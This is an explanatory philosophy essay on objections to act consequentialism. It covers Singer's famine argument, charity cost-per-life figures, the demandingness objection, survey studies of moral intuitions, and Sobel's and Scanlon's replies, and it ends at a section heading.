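# Objections to maximising the good as a guide to action: demandingness, aggregation and constant trade-offs

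## What it means to maximise the good

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences overall. Its oldest and best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For utilitarians, the good is the sum of everyone's well-being, with each person's weighted equally. Someone who followed this view would always choose the option that does the most good for everyone affected.

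Hardly anyone lives by maximising the good, and many philosophers think that nobody should, or at least that nobody has to. The view combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately, and the objections are easier to follow once these are separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven such claims in the classical version. Four of them matter most in deciding whether to live by it.

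### The parts of the view

Maximising the good starts with ranking outcomes from better to worse. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, takes the defining feature of all consequentialist theories to be that they rank outcomes and make the moral standing of an act depend on where its outcome ranks. "Outcome" is meant very broadly. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, imagines helping a child with her homework. She grows up to be president and averts a nuclear war, and as a result a certain island still exists a thousand years later. The island's survival is one of the consequences of helping with the homework.

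Ranking outcomes does not settle what makes an outcome good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory ranking outcomes by the number of goats in Texas would have the same structure, although nobody holds it. Utilitarians rank outcomes by well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. They disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and achievement.

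Maximising the good also involves impartiality, which means that a given amount of well-being is worth the same whoever has it, whether a neighbour, a stranger abroad or the agent herself. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the defence of utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), distinguished this attitude from altruism. The impartial agent counts herself "neither more nor less" than anyone else. Smart thought pure altruism would not work as a rule for everybody, since two people who each insist that the other go through a door first will never get through it.

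Maximising the good also involves adding up well-being across people, which philosophers call aggregation. The value of an outcome is the total well-being in it, so improving five lives is five times as good as improving one life by the same amount. The old slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is wrong on this point. Suppose a policy gives sixty people one unit of well-being each and takes two units from each of forty others. Most people gain, but the total falls by twenty, so a utilitarian opposes the policy.

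The last part is the maximising rule, under which only the best available option is right. A person could accept the ranking, the impartiality and the addition, agree that saving two strangers is better than saving one, and still deny that it is always wrong to choose less than the best. Several philosophers who favour the rest of the theory have weakened or dropped this rule.

### The formula, and a small example

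Agents rarely know what will come of their acts, so the usual formula works with probabilities. Let $A$ be the set of acts open to the agent, $p(s \mid a)$ the probability that act $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $w_i(s)$ the well-being of person $i$ in that outcome. The utilitarian tells her to choose

$$a^{*} = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{s} p(s \mid a) \sum_{i} w_i(s).$$

The inner sum adds up everyone's well-being in a single outcome. Impartiality in the formula means only that $w_i$ is unweighted. The outer sum averages these totals over the possible outcomes to give the act's expected value, and the "arg max" picks the act with the highest expected value.

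Vallentyne gives a case with three people and three possible actions, where the results are certain and only the inner sum matters:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Mary | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| John | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 30 |

Action 3 is wrong. The other two tie for best, so the agent may do either. But if Jane is the one choosing, and John gets 41 from Action 2 instead of 40, Action 2 totals 91 and Action 1 becomes wrong. Jane must then give up ten units of her own well-being and make Mary lose ten so that John can gain twenty-one. She must do this even though the total is only one unit higher, and it makes no difference that ten of the lost units are her own.

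The table assumes that well-being comes in units and that one can compare Jane's units with John's, which Vallentyne himself describes as controversial. It also ignores how well-being is spread, so an outcome that gives John 99 units and the two women none ranks level with one that gives each of them 33.

The outer sum matters when outcomes are uncertain. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *Elements and Types of Utilitarianism*, compare a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50 per cent chance of saving 150. The first has an expected value of 100 lives and the second of 75, so we should choose the first, even though the second is five times as likely to save anybody. Some utilitarians instead judge acts by their actual results. Smart kept both standards, calling the act that produces the best results "right" and the act that looks best on the agent's evidence "rational".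 The expected version is the relevant one for guiding action, since people can't act on facts they don't have.

### Why people find it attractive

Two simple thoughts lie behind the view: more good seems better than less, and it is hard to see why one person's good should matter more than another's. Smart appealed to a feeling he expected his readers to share, a general wish for people to be happy, and did not claim to prove utilitarianism. He thought that anyone who keeps to a moral rule when avoidable misery follows should explain why. Many defenders similarly argue that nearly everyone already accepts a reason to make the world better when they can. On this approach, critics must show that morality contains anything more.

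These thoughts support the ranking better than they support the maximising rule. Moving from "this would be best" to "you must do it" requires a further premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) calls the "good-ought tie-up": if an act is the best one available, the reasons for it outweigh all the others, and so failing to do it is wrong. The premise has some appeal, but the entry replies that "ought" can express a recommendation as well as a requirement. If someone says you ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition, they are recommending it, and you do nothing wrong by staying at home. If they say you ought to attend the faculty meeting, they may mean that you have to. A critic can therefore accept that doing the most good one can is recommended but deny that it is required.

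### Why no good deed is optional

Ordinary morality recognises acts that are better than duty requires, which philosophers call supererogatory. The standard example comes from J. O. Urmson, who in 1958 described a squad of soldiers practising with live grenades. One grenade slips and rolls towards the group, and a soldier throws himself on it to save the rest. His act is morally splendid, and nobody would say that he had only done his duty.

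According to Archer's *Supererogation and Consequentialism*, a supererogatory act must be morally permitted but not required, and it must be morally better than at least one other permitted option. No act can meet the second condition under the maximising rule. If a soldier can leap onto a grenade or stand still, and leaping is better, then standing still is wrong because he has passed over a better option. His duty is to leap or do something equally good.

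Maximising the good leaves no room for going beyond duty, even when two actions tie for best. In the original table, Jane could choose either Action 1 or Action 2, but neither was better than the other, so there was nothing heroic about her choice. Some consequentialists, including Shelly Kagan and Fred Feldman, accept this result and say that we ought always to do the best we can.

On the maximising view, an act is right exactly when it is worth at least as much as its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up by doing it. Since everyone's well-being goes into the sum, what a person gives up by spending money on herself is largely the well-being of others. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell's *The Demandingness Objection* (2023) gives the example of a restaurant meal. The same money would buy several bednets, each of which protects two children in a poor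 country from malaria for about two years. The diner's pleasure is worth far less than that protection, so it seems that she should have eaten at home.

The same goes for hours. An evening on social media could have been an evening of volunteering, or of extra paid work with the wages going to charity. Nor does the amount have to be large. Tanyi, in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, repeats the case of someone wondering whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to an unusually effective charity. Giving up one bar of chocolate is no hardship, but the same reasoning applies to the next pound, and the one after that, and whoever follows it every time ends up very poor. (Peter Singer's famous argument of 1972 reaches demands of a similar size without assuming the maximising rule.)

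The view allows some comfort. A person who never rests will burn out and do less good in the long run, so an occasional treat can be the best use of her money. But she may have the treat only because it keeps her useful, and Vallentyne thinks this would still rule out most of what people ordinarily spend on themselves.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A person can be a utilitarian without calculating the consequences of every choice. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. A decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who object that the theory is hard to apply have confused the two. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer can play well without calculating the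 forces.

The criterion can even count against calculating. Working out consequences takes time, and people make mistakes, often in their own favour. Smart describes a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs. If he weighs up the results of breaking his word, he may well talk himself into the higher salary by underrating the loss of trust and overrating the good he could do with the money. He is more likely to do what an unbiased utilitarian would advise if he simply keeps the promise. Similarly, someone who sees a person drowning should jump in without first considering whether the swimmer might be a dangerous criminal.

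Utilitarians disagree about when to use the utilitarian criterion to make decisions. G. E. Moore held that one should never reason as an act utilitarian in concrete cases. Smart thought that an exaggeration. He held that rules of thumb were for occasions when there is no time to think or when thinking would do more harm than good, and that anyone who does stop to deliberate should consider the likely effect on everyone's well-being. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell know of nobody who has defended using the criterion for every decision.

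With this distinction, defenders can easily answer the complaint that no one could trace all the consequences of an act before performing it. They also use it when critics say that a utilitarian would make a cold friend or spouse. It helps much less with the restaurant meal. The diner may never do the calculation, and may have excellent reasons not to, but if the money would have done more good spent on bednets, her act is still wrong by the criterion.

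### Effective altruism, and the objections

The best-known attempt to put something like this aim into practice is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given money or time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, reproduced in Quotables' *definition of ea* (2018), describes it as a project, comparable to science, and does not claim that people are always obliged to maximise the good. Many members do not believe that they are, and the pledge MacAskill mentions in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* is to give at least 10 per cent of one's income for life, which is far less than a well-paid person could give. An argument against the obligation to maximise therefore does not apply to much of the movement. An argument that maximising is a bad aim to organise a life around would apply more widely, because a person can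 adopt the aim without believing that she is obliged to.

Objections to maximising the good have a long history and fall into three kinds. Some concern the demands on the agent, who seems to owe the world almost everything she has. Others concern the claims of the other individuals affected, since one person may have to bear a heavy loss because smaller gains to many people add up to more. The rest concern the quality of a life led this way, and whether someone who views her own projects and friendships from an impersonal standpoint can still have them in the way that makes them worth having.

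Critics often treat these objections as one, but Tanyi gives good reason to separate them. The theory is so demanding partly because there is so much poverty that donations could relieve but don't. In a richer and fairer world, its followers might have to give up very little, but the theory would still let enough small gains to many people outweigh a grave loss to one.

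## Singer's argument and the demandingness objection

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medicine. Britain had given £14.75 million, roughly a twentieth of what it had already spent on the Concorde airliner. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly by giving so little, and that they ought to change their whole way of life. Most discussion of how much morality can require of a person goes back to his essay.

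### The argument

Singer's argument has four premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief agencies, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death.
4. They can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

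It follows that they ought to give. Singer did not argue for the first premise, which he thought few people would deny. The utilitarianism.net *Study Guide* to his essay rightly separates the third and fourth premises, which are easy to confuse. A critic can reject the third by holding that aid never works, or the fourth by holding that her own comforts matter as much as a stranger's life.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Singer supported with an example. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy matters very little and the child's death would be very bad.

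People who aren't utilitarians can also accept Singer's premise. He used "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" to mean causing something comparably bad, failing to promote a comparable good, or doing something wrong in itself. Someone who believes that theft is always wrong can therefore accept the premise without having to steal for famine relief. The premise also doesn't cover making comfortable people happier. In a world without preventable disasters it would create no obligations, whereas the maximising rule would still apply.

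The premise makes no exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help. Singer thought distance was irrelevant on any view that treats people impartially, provided that help could reach them, and by 1971 it could. He also thought it absurd to say that the man at the pond would have less of a duty if he saw other people watching the child and doing nothing.

Singer also considered a more careful version of this argument. If everyone in his position gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, so perhaps he need give only £5. He replied that this shows only what he would owe if everyone else gave, and they don't. (Whether a person must make up for what others fail to give is a question that arises for less demanding versions of the view.) He also rejected the claim that disaster would follow if everyone gave everything at once, because people who know that others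 are giving know that less is needed, and so they owe less.

If Singer is right, we usually draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place. We praise people who give to famine relief and think no worse of those who buy new clothes instead. He argues that buying clothes merely to look well dressed is wrong when the money could keep someone from starving.

### Strong and moderate versions

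The second premise above is the strong version, which Singer believed. He also offered a moderate version, which requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both versions require us to save the child in the pond, but they differ when giving involves a serious sacrifice. Losing a career or a home is morally significant, although it's less bad than a child's death. Under the strong version, a person must accept that loss if it's necessary to save a child, but the moderate version allows her to refuse.

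Singer used the moderate version to show that even a weak principle has large consequences. He thought that if people followed it, the consumer society would slow down and perhaps disappear, because people spend so much on things that don't matter. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that Singer never said what counts as morally significant, so someone could sincerely believe that dressing fashionably does. In a later postscript, Singer accepted this criticism and conceded that the moderate version made the duty to help too easy to avoid, but he stood by the strong version.

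### What it costs to save a life

The figures usually quoted today come from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists these estimates of the average cost of saving a life through grants made between 2022 and 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
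| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

A larger and more recent grant falls in the same range. In 2026 GiveWell committed $276 million to malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expected this to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death prevented.

These figures are far higher than those in some charity appeals. GiveWell (2017) discusses the claim that a $10 net can save a life. A net costs very little, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it. The Congo grant is expected to put about 46 million additional nets into use, or nearly 700 for every death averted. Saving a life therefore costs much more than replacing a pair of trousers ruined in a pond, but many people in rich countries can still afford it, some of them every year.

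### The demand repeats

The man who saves the drowning child can then go home, but someone who gives $4,000 to a malaria charity or gives up a bar of chocolate faces the same choice again, because the next child needs help just as much.

No single donor will run out of people to help, because that would take an enormous amount of giving. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes. GiveWell expected the programmes it funded in its 2025 reporting year to save about 86,000 lives.

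Singer's strong version does have a stopping point, which he called the level of marginal utility. It is the point at which giving more would cause the giver and her dependants as much suffering as the gift would relieve. A simple model shows roughly where it lies. Assume that a person's well-being rises with the logarithm of her yearly income $y$, and that the same curve holds for everyone:

$$w(y) = \ln y, \qquad w'(y) = \frac{1}{y}.$$

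The value of one more pound is then inversely proportional to income. For someone on £600 a year compared with someone on £60,000, the ratio is

$$\frac{1/600}{1/60{,}000} = 100,$$

so a pound does a hundred times as much good in the poorer person's hands. Once the donor has given away half her income, a pound still does fifty times as much good for the poorer person, and even when she is down to £1,200 it does twice as much. The ratio reaches one only when their incomes are equal.

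In this model, the donor loses exactly as much well-being when her income is halved as one poor person gains when theirs is doubled. But half her income, £30,000, would double the incomes of fifty people on £600. She would keep giving until incomes were equal, at £30,300 each if there were only one poor person in the world, but about £659 each if there were a thousand. Singer reached this conclusion without the algebra, writing that giving to the level of marginal utility would bring a person very near the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee.

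Any curve on which extra money matters less the more one has gives the same result as the logarithm, as long as the curve is the same for everyone. The effect of giving on earning could change this result. A donor who can no longer afford the bus to work will soon have nothing to give, so she should stop before then. Singer made the same point about countries, arguing that one that gave away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25 per cent. Allowing for this effect leaves the donor with more than £600, but probably with much less than she is used to.

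### The objection

Many people hear all this and conclude that something has gone wrong. Philosophers call the resulting argument the demandingness objection. Let $D$ stand for a very large sacrifice, such as giving until one is nearly as poor as the people one is helping:

1. Act consequentialism requires us to do $D$.
2. No true morality requires us to do $D$.
3. So act consequentialism is false.

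The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject a premise. The same argument works against Singer's strong principle, which also requires something like $D$.

In *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) built his discussion around a woman he called Affluent, who lives in a rich country and already gives a significant amount to charity. She can afford to donate to a good international aid organisation or to buy music lessons for her children, but not both. She loves her children and buys the lessons, knowing that the money would have done far more good at the charity. Consequentialists must say that she acts wrongly, and the objection is that this is unreasonable.

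It matters that Affluent has already given, because if she had never given anything, we might agree that she ought to start. But her earlier gifts make no difference under the maximising rule, because all that counts is what this cheque could do. A drawback of the example is that the lessons are for her children, so a reader who sides with her may be thinking about what parents owe their children rather than how much Affluent herself has to give up.

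A consequentialist might try to deny that Affluent has to give up the lessons. Some have argued that we know so little about distant people that our money does more good close to home, but Mulgan thought it fairly obvious that the best aid agencies would do more with it. Another suggestion, which he took from Derek Parfit, is that Affluent acts wrongly but deserves no blame, because it is good for parents to love their children and a loving parent will sometimes put them ahead of a stranger in greater need. Mulgan doubted that this would clear her of blame. She expects appeals from charities, and she must have known that with her present motives she would keep turning them down. With more impartial motives, she would have done much more good.

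Singer rejected the second premise, and so did Shelly Kagan, who thought that morality is this demanding. Mulgan replied that the idea of some limit is very compelling, even if people disagree about where it lies. But an objector still has to draw a limit that excuses Affluent without also excusing a man who walks past the child drowning in the pond to protect his trousers.

Someone could accept the objection and still keep most of consequentialism. Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024) write in *Kant and Overdemandingness I* that a theory that demands too much should be rejected "or at least moderated".

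### What counts as a cost

Critics who say that the sacrifice is too great can mean several things by "sacrifice". The most obvious is lost well-being, which is what the logarithm was measuring. Another is the loss of a personal project. Suppose a woman has spent ten years writing a history of her town and gives it up to earn money for malaria nets. She may be just as happy a year later, but the book will never exist, and it mattered to her for more than the pleasure it gave. (Bernard Williams made this kind of loss the centre of a separate objection, about integrity.)

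A person can also lose options. Samuel Scheffler called a moral theory confining to the extent that it narrows the range of things a person may do. *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory* reports a reply from Liam Murphy, who thinks that much of this loss is a loss of well-being, because people dislike having few options and miss what they could have done with more. That seems right about most cases but not all. Imagine a nurse who loves working in refugee camps and would choose it over any other job. The maximising rule may not reduce her well-being, but it still forbids her to do anything else. If that seems objectionable, the reason isn't a loss of well-being.

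Garrett Cullity, in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018), similarly separates the depth of a theory's demands from their breadth. Deep demands greatly reduce the agent's welfare, while broad ones apply to every part of life. Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, think breadth is no fault in a theory. Their example is brushing one's teeth, which is normally too trivial to judge morally but becomes a moral matter if someone is attacking one's wife in the next room. This shows that any act can be open to moral judgement. But a theory could apply to every act and still permit most of them, which the maximising rule hardly ever does.

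### Adding up the sacrifices

A donor who has given many times may feel that she has done enough. Whether she can say so depends on which of two approaches, distinguished by Cullity, she uses to count her sacrifices. On the iterative approach, she considers each sacrifice on its own and asks whether it is too much to give up for the person it would help. On the aggregative approach, she asks whether her total sacrifice, including the next gift, is too much.

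The difference matters even for Singer's moderate version. Losing one pound is never morally significant, so a person who considers each pound separately never finds a reason to stop, and she keeps giving until her total loss is plainly significant. On the aggregative approach she can stop much sooner, because she compares everything she has given with the one life now at stake, and at some point her total sacrifice is greater.

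It's not clear that she is entitled to this comparison. Suppose each of her $n$ gifts costs her $c$ and saves a life worth $L$. Comparing all the gifts with all the lives means comparing $nc$ with $nL$, which gives the same answer as comparing $c$ with $L$. The total helps her case only if she compares $nc$ with a single $L$, which counts all her gifts but leaves out the people she has already saved. If she leaves them out because they are in the past, she must also leave out the money she has already given.

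She might answer that the losses all fall on her, while the benefits are spread over many people. That difference is real, but the child who needs the next net has received nothing from her earlier gifts and can fairly ask why it should count against him. Each further gift is a greater sacrifice because she is poorer, but the iterative approach already takes account of that.

### Do people share the intuition?

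The second premise of the objection rests largely on an intuition, a judgement that seems right without any argument for it. Philosophers had usually assumed that nearly everybody shared it. Bruder and Tanyi (2014) tested that assumption in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?* by asking people.

In their first study, 143 students and staff at a German university read short scenarios. In one, a newly qualified engineer can go to Africa to build an orphanage that nobody else will build, or take a job in a friend's firm. The researchers increased the sacrifice involved in going by making the job at home lucrative, or the one the engineer had always dreamed of, or both. Participants said what they would do, what "the thing to do" was overall, and what morality demanded.

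The larger the sacrifice, the fewer people favoured making it. But even when the sacrifice was largest, on average fewer than half said that the self-interested option was the thing to do. The highest figure was 63 per cent, for keeping an inheritance to buy a house one had wanted since childhood. Other research on moral intuitions has often found agreement of around 90 per cent. When Bruder and Tanyi counted only those who also said that morality did not demand the sacrifice, the average fell below 28 per cent.

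In their second study, they asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. Some first had to think of three ways to spend the money, and some had the impression that they had earned it. The group that met both conditions thought on average that it would be reasonable to keep a little under €60, but would have kept €67.50. Across all the groups, people thought that morality allowed them to keep only about €26.

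The larger survey by Tanyi and Bruder gave similar results in a sample of 1,001 people, largely representative of German adults in gender, age and education. The researchers dropped two of the eight scenarios, in which hardly anyone favoured the self-interested option. Dropping them, if anything, helped the objection. When the demands were highest, fewer than 55 per cent rejected the sacrifice, and fewer than 29 per cent did so on the stricter count. People with less schooling rejected it slightly more often, but no educational group reached 57 per cent.

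These studies count against the idea that everyone finds such sacrifices too much to ask. They are weaker evidence about the objection itself, partly because participants had to choose between two options in the scenario questions, both when asked what to do and when asked what morality demanded. Someone who thinks building the orphanage is admirable but optional could not say so, and might well have picked it both times despite agreeing with the objection.

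The sacrifices were also small compared with $D$. Giving up a good job or an inheritance is a serious loss, but it happens only once. No scenario required people to keep giving until they were nearly as poor as those they were helping. In the €100 study, where people could choose any split, they thought on average that it was morally acceptable to keep about a quarter of the money, even though that money could have gone to vaccinations for children.

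The later *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* raises a different worry, that a survey answer may not record an intuition at all. It proposes seven features of a genuine moral intuition, including that it is spontaneous, not inferred, stable and motivating. It then sets out a more complex experimental method to test for these features.

A better survey might find that almost everyone shares the intuition, but that would not have changed Singer's mind. He wrote that how people in fact judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". He thought that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

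## Whether the agent's sacrifice can count against a theory

The demandingness objection depends on the premise that no true morality requires a sacrifice as large as $D$. So far the main support for that premise has been that the sacrifice seems too great. A critic who says this may mean only that act consequentialism requires something that morality leaves optional. This is an ordinary counterexample, and it doesn't explain why the act is optional. Or she may mean that the act is optional *because* it would require too great a sacrifice from the agent.

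White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, contrasts the demandingness objection with another common complaint, that utilitarianism is too permissive when it allows serious harm to one person for small benefits to many. People who make this complaint object to the permissiveness only because they think the harm is wrong, whereas critics who call a theory too demanding usually think that demandingness is a fault in itself. David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) attacks the latter view.

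### Joe and Sally

In Sobel's main example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets the other. The transfer would make things better overall, so act consequentialism requires Joe to give up the kidney. Most people think he may refuse, and according to the objection, this is because he would lose so much.

Sobel then looks at the case from Sally's side. A morality that lets Joe refuse leaves her to die, and she could complain that this costs her too much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing a kidney costs Joe 10 units of well-being and that dying costs Sally 50:

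| | Joe loses | Sally loses |
|---|---|---|
| Joe must give the kidney | 10 | 0 |
| Joe may refuse, and does | 0 | 50 |

People lose more under the permissive morality, whether we count the total loss or the largest loss to any one person. Yet nobody raises the demandingness objection on Sally's behalf. People call only the stricter morality demanding because they give more weight to losses that a morality requires than to losses that it permits by not requiring others to help.

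Act consequentialists reject that difference. They think Sally's death is just as bad if Joe lets it happen as if he causes it. Anyone who calls only the stricter morality demanding has therefore already rejected act consequentialism, and needs an argument other than demandingness for doing so.

One reply is that a "demand" means something required, so a morality that lets Sally die demands nothing of her. Sobel is willing to use the word that way. But a morality that demands more in this sense might leave people with smaller losses overall, and we would still need a reason to care more about what a morality demands than about what people lose under it. Scanlon (2025), who isn't a consequentialist, makes a related point in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. He thinks talk of demandingness draws attention to people who are well enough off to make sacrifices, when we should also ask whether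 those who need help could accept what would happen to them without it.

### Costs over a lifetime

The demandingness objection should perhaps concern the total sacrifice a theory requires over a whole life, rather than a single sacrifice such as donating a kidney. Any plausible morality requires a great deal on rare occasions, but act consequentialism seems to do so all the time.

This version is hard to defend. If everybody followed act consequentialism and coordinated successfully, people would produce the highest total wellbeing, so the average person would be at least as well off over a lifetime as under any other morality. Someone who did not know whether she would be rich or poor, healthy or ill, would therefore have no reason to complain.

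An affluent donor does know, and she can expect to lose. Sobel suggests keeping the objection going by counting only the "compliance cost", what a person loses by doing as the theory requires. As the world is now, this cost is much higher for act consequentialism than for its main rivals. But this measure leaves out Sally again. She may never have to give anything up, and may still have a short and miserable life because nobody had to help her. Sobel compares this to complaining about high taxes while ignoring the benefits they pay for.

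Someone might object that the main problem is that the theory's demands never let up, and that occasional breaks would make it bearable. Sobel replies that people who go without help get no breaks from their diminished lives either.

Sobel (2020), in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, also asks us to suppose that how demanding a morality is depends only on the burdens it requires people to impose on themselves. We could then make a morality less demanding by requiring people to take each other's kidneys by force instead of giving up their own. That would clearly be a worse morality, so this way of measuring demands seems to miss what matters.

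### The sacrifices common morality requires

Shelly Kagan and Liam Murphy had already compared the duty to help with the duty not to harm. Suppose Sally could save herself by kidnapping Joe and taking his kidney. Common morality forbids this, and if she obeys she will die. Her sacrifice is far greater than Joe's would be if he gave her the kidney, as act consequentialism requires, but hardly anyone thinks the prohibition is too demanding. Murphy concluded that sacrifice alone can't explain why only the duty to help seems excessive. White gives less dramatic examples, in which a person's best way out of misery is to threaten an innocent person or falsely accuse someone of a crime.

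Kagan and Murphy compare costs to people who comply with a requirement. Sobel also counts the cost to Sally when morality permits Joe to do nothing, a cost Murphy doesn't regard as a demand. Murphy argues that since we don't credit a morality with the kindnesses it merely permits, we shouldn't hold the losses it merely permits against it. In reply, Sobel imagines a morality like the ordinary one, except that anybody may do anything to Joe. It permits his losses without requiring them, but he could surely complain that it was too hard on him.

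Common morality can also require great sacrifices to help others. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, describes a village whose residents have agreed to take turns keeping watch at night. A guard who sees attackers is supposed to blow a horn, which will draw them towards her and may get her killed. She must blow it because the others depend on her and she has slept safely while they took the same risk. York thinks this holds even if attackers come every few nights, so that the duty is dangerous for everyone and not just one unlucky guard.

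A defender of the objection can point out that the guard agreed to the risk, whereas Joe agreed to nothing. That difference is real, but it concerns the reasons for the sacrifice, not its size. If someone can be required to risk her life when the reasons are good enough, no fixed amount of sacrifice is always too much. York concludes that a required sacrifice can be too great only relative to the reasons for it.

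### Independent grounds for the distinction

Sobel claims that the objection needs a difference between required and permitted costs that it can't itself establish. He doesn't claim that the two matter equally, so a defender of the objection can still look elsewhere for support for the difference.

Woollard (2016), in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, replies to Sobel, Kagan and Murphy. She discusses three sets of cases in which people seem to treat some costs as more important than others, and argues that each has its own explanation. Sobel's later paper quotes one of her central ideas, that it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality requires. This would give Joe's loss a special role, because he has to choose it, whereas nobody expects Sally to choose her death.

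Sobel replies that the idea helps only if people have strong reason to favour themselves. If they have equally strong reason to help someone in desperate need, it may be reasonable to expect Joe to give up the kidney. The kidnapping is also a problem for the idea. If a lost kidney is too much to expect of Joe, death should be far too much to expect of Sally, yet she must accept it and leave him alone. To explain that, a defender has to add that harming people is worse than failing to help them, which is again a separate break with act consequentialism.

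McElwee's *Demandingness Objections in Ethics* (2017) also replies to both Sobel and Murphy. According to White, McElwee thinks that an agent's sacrifices are special because she has to impose them on herself, and most people can't bring themselves to accept very heavy burdens for strangers. He holds that an act is obligatory only if we could fairly blame someone for not doing it. According to a passage quoted in *Demandingness and Praiseworthiness*, it is enough to make "significant sacrifices" for others, even if they fall short of the best one could do.

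McElwee explains in his talk of the same title that the objection applies mainly to a theory's account of what is required, not to its ranking of acts. He can therefore agree with an act consequentialist that giving the kidney would be best and that Sally stands to lose more than Joe, but deny that Joe has to give it.

White doubts that we can use people's motivation to decide how much morality requires of them. People's willingness to make a sacrifice often depends on whether they already think they have to. It also depends on their upbringing and on the institutions around them, which may themselves be at fault. Many slave owners would have found it very hard to free the people they enslaved, but they were still required to do so. McElwee can still separate ranking from requirement without appealing to motivation, but would then need some other account of how much is required.

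### A sign of some other fault

An intuition about sacrifice could also be evidence against a theory even if it doesn't show what is wrong with the theory. Sobel allows for this modest version of the objection and gives the example of Harriet Tubman. After escaping from slavery, she made between 13 and 19 journeys back to Maryland and rescued between 70 and 300 people, despite seizures from a childhood head injury and rewards for her capture. She could still have done more good, perhaps by making one more trip or by rescuing people who were easier to reach instead of going where she had family. The maximising rule therefore implies that she acted wrongly. Sobel says that such a complaint would be outrageous.

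Few people feel as sure about their own donations as they do about Tubman, so her case is better evidence than most. It counts against a rule that makes it wrong to do anything less than the best. A theory without that rule could hold that Tubman did far more than enough and still require comfortable donors to give much more than they do.

*Care and demandingness*, an essay on the blog Hands and Cities, questions whether a moral theory's demandingness is evidence against it. The essay notes that similar objections make little sense about matters of fact or a person's own interests. A patient can't reasonably doubt a diagnosis because the treatment would be exhausting. Moral requirements may be different, since people hold one another to them and blame those who fall short. But the more someone thinks of morality as simply caring about other people, the less reason they have to expect the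 sacrifices to be small.

White suggests that the underlying fault may be that utilitarianism makes each of us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He thinks this is a better way to understand its demands than the loss of well-being. This would explain why the ban on kidnapping doesn't seem demanding, since it makes Sally responsible only for her own conduct. It also supports Sobel's suspicion that the objection isn't really about the size of the sacrifice.

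### Authority over one's own life

Many people would say that Joe may refuse simply because it is his kidney. If a person has special authority over her own body and time, other people's needs don't automatically override it. This would explain both why Joe may keep the kidney and why Sally may not take it. But it is a claim about what belongs to Joe, not about how much he would lose, and it needs its own defence.

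Scanlon tries to give one within contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He takes up a case from Derek Parfit in which Grey could give White an organ, and would lose a few years of life while White gained many more. If we compare only those years, it seems White could reject any principle that lets Grey keep the organ.

Scanlon replies that we should compare what it would be like to live under each principle. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, White couldn't count on keeping his new one, because a third person might need it more. Everyone could be a donor as well as a recipient, so everyone has reason to want secure possession of their own body. The same argument doesn't excuse someone who walks past a drowning child, because being rescued is just as valuable to the child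 even if he may one day have to make a small sacrifice to rescue somebody else.

Scanlon admits some doubts. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious that the reasons for wanting security outweigh the reasons for wanting to be able to demand an organ. The first judgement may therefore not depend on the second.

The argument also works less well for money than for organs. A bednet protects a child no matter how many other people have claims on the donor. Nearly anyone might need a kidney, but a rich donor is very unlikely to need a bednet from the family that receives hers, so she and the family don't have the same reasons to want protection from such demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* adds that owning something shows at most that others may not take it by force, not that one has no duty to give it away. Similarly, Joe might be wrong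 to refuse to give his kidney even if nobody may cut it out of him.

### Whether the intuition is self-serving

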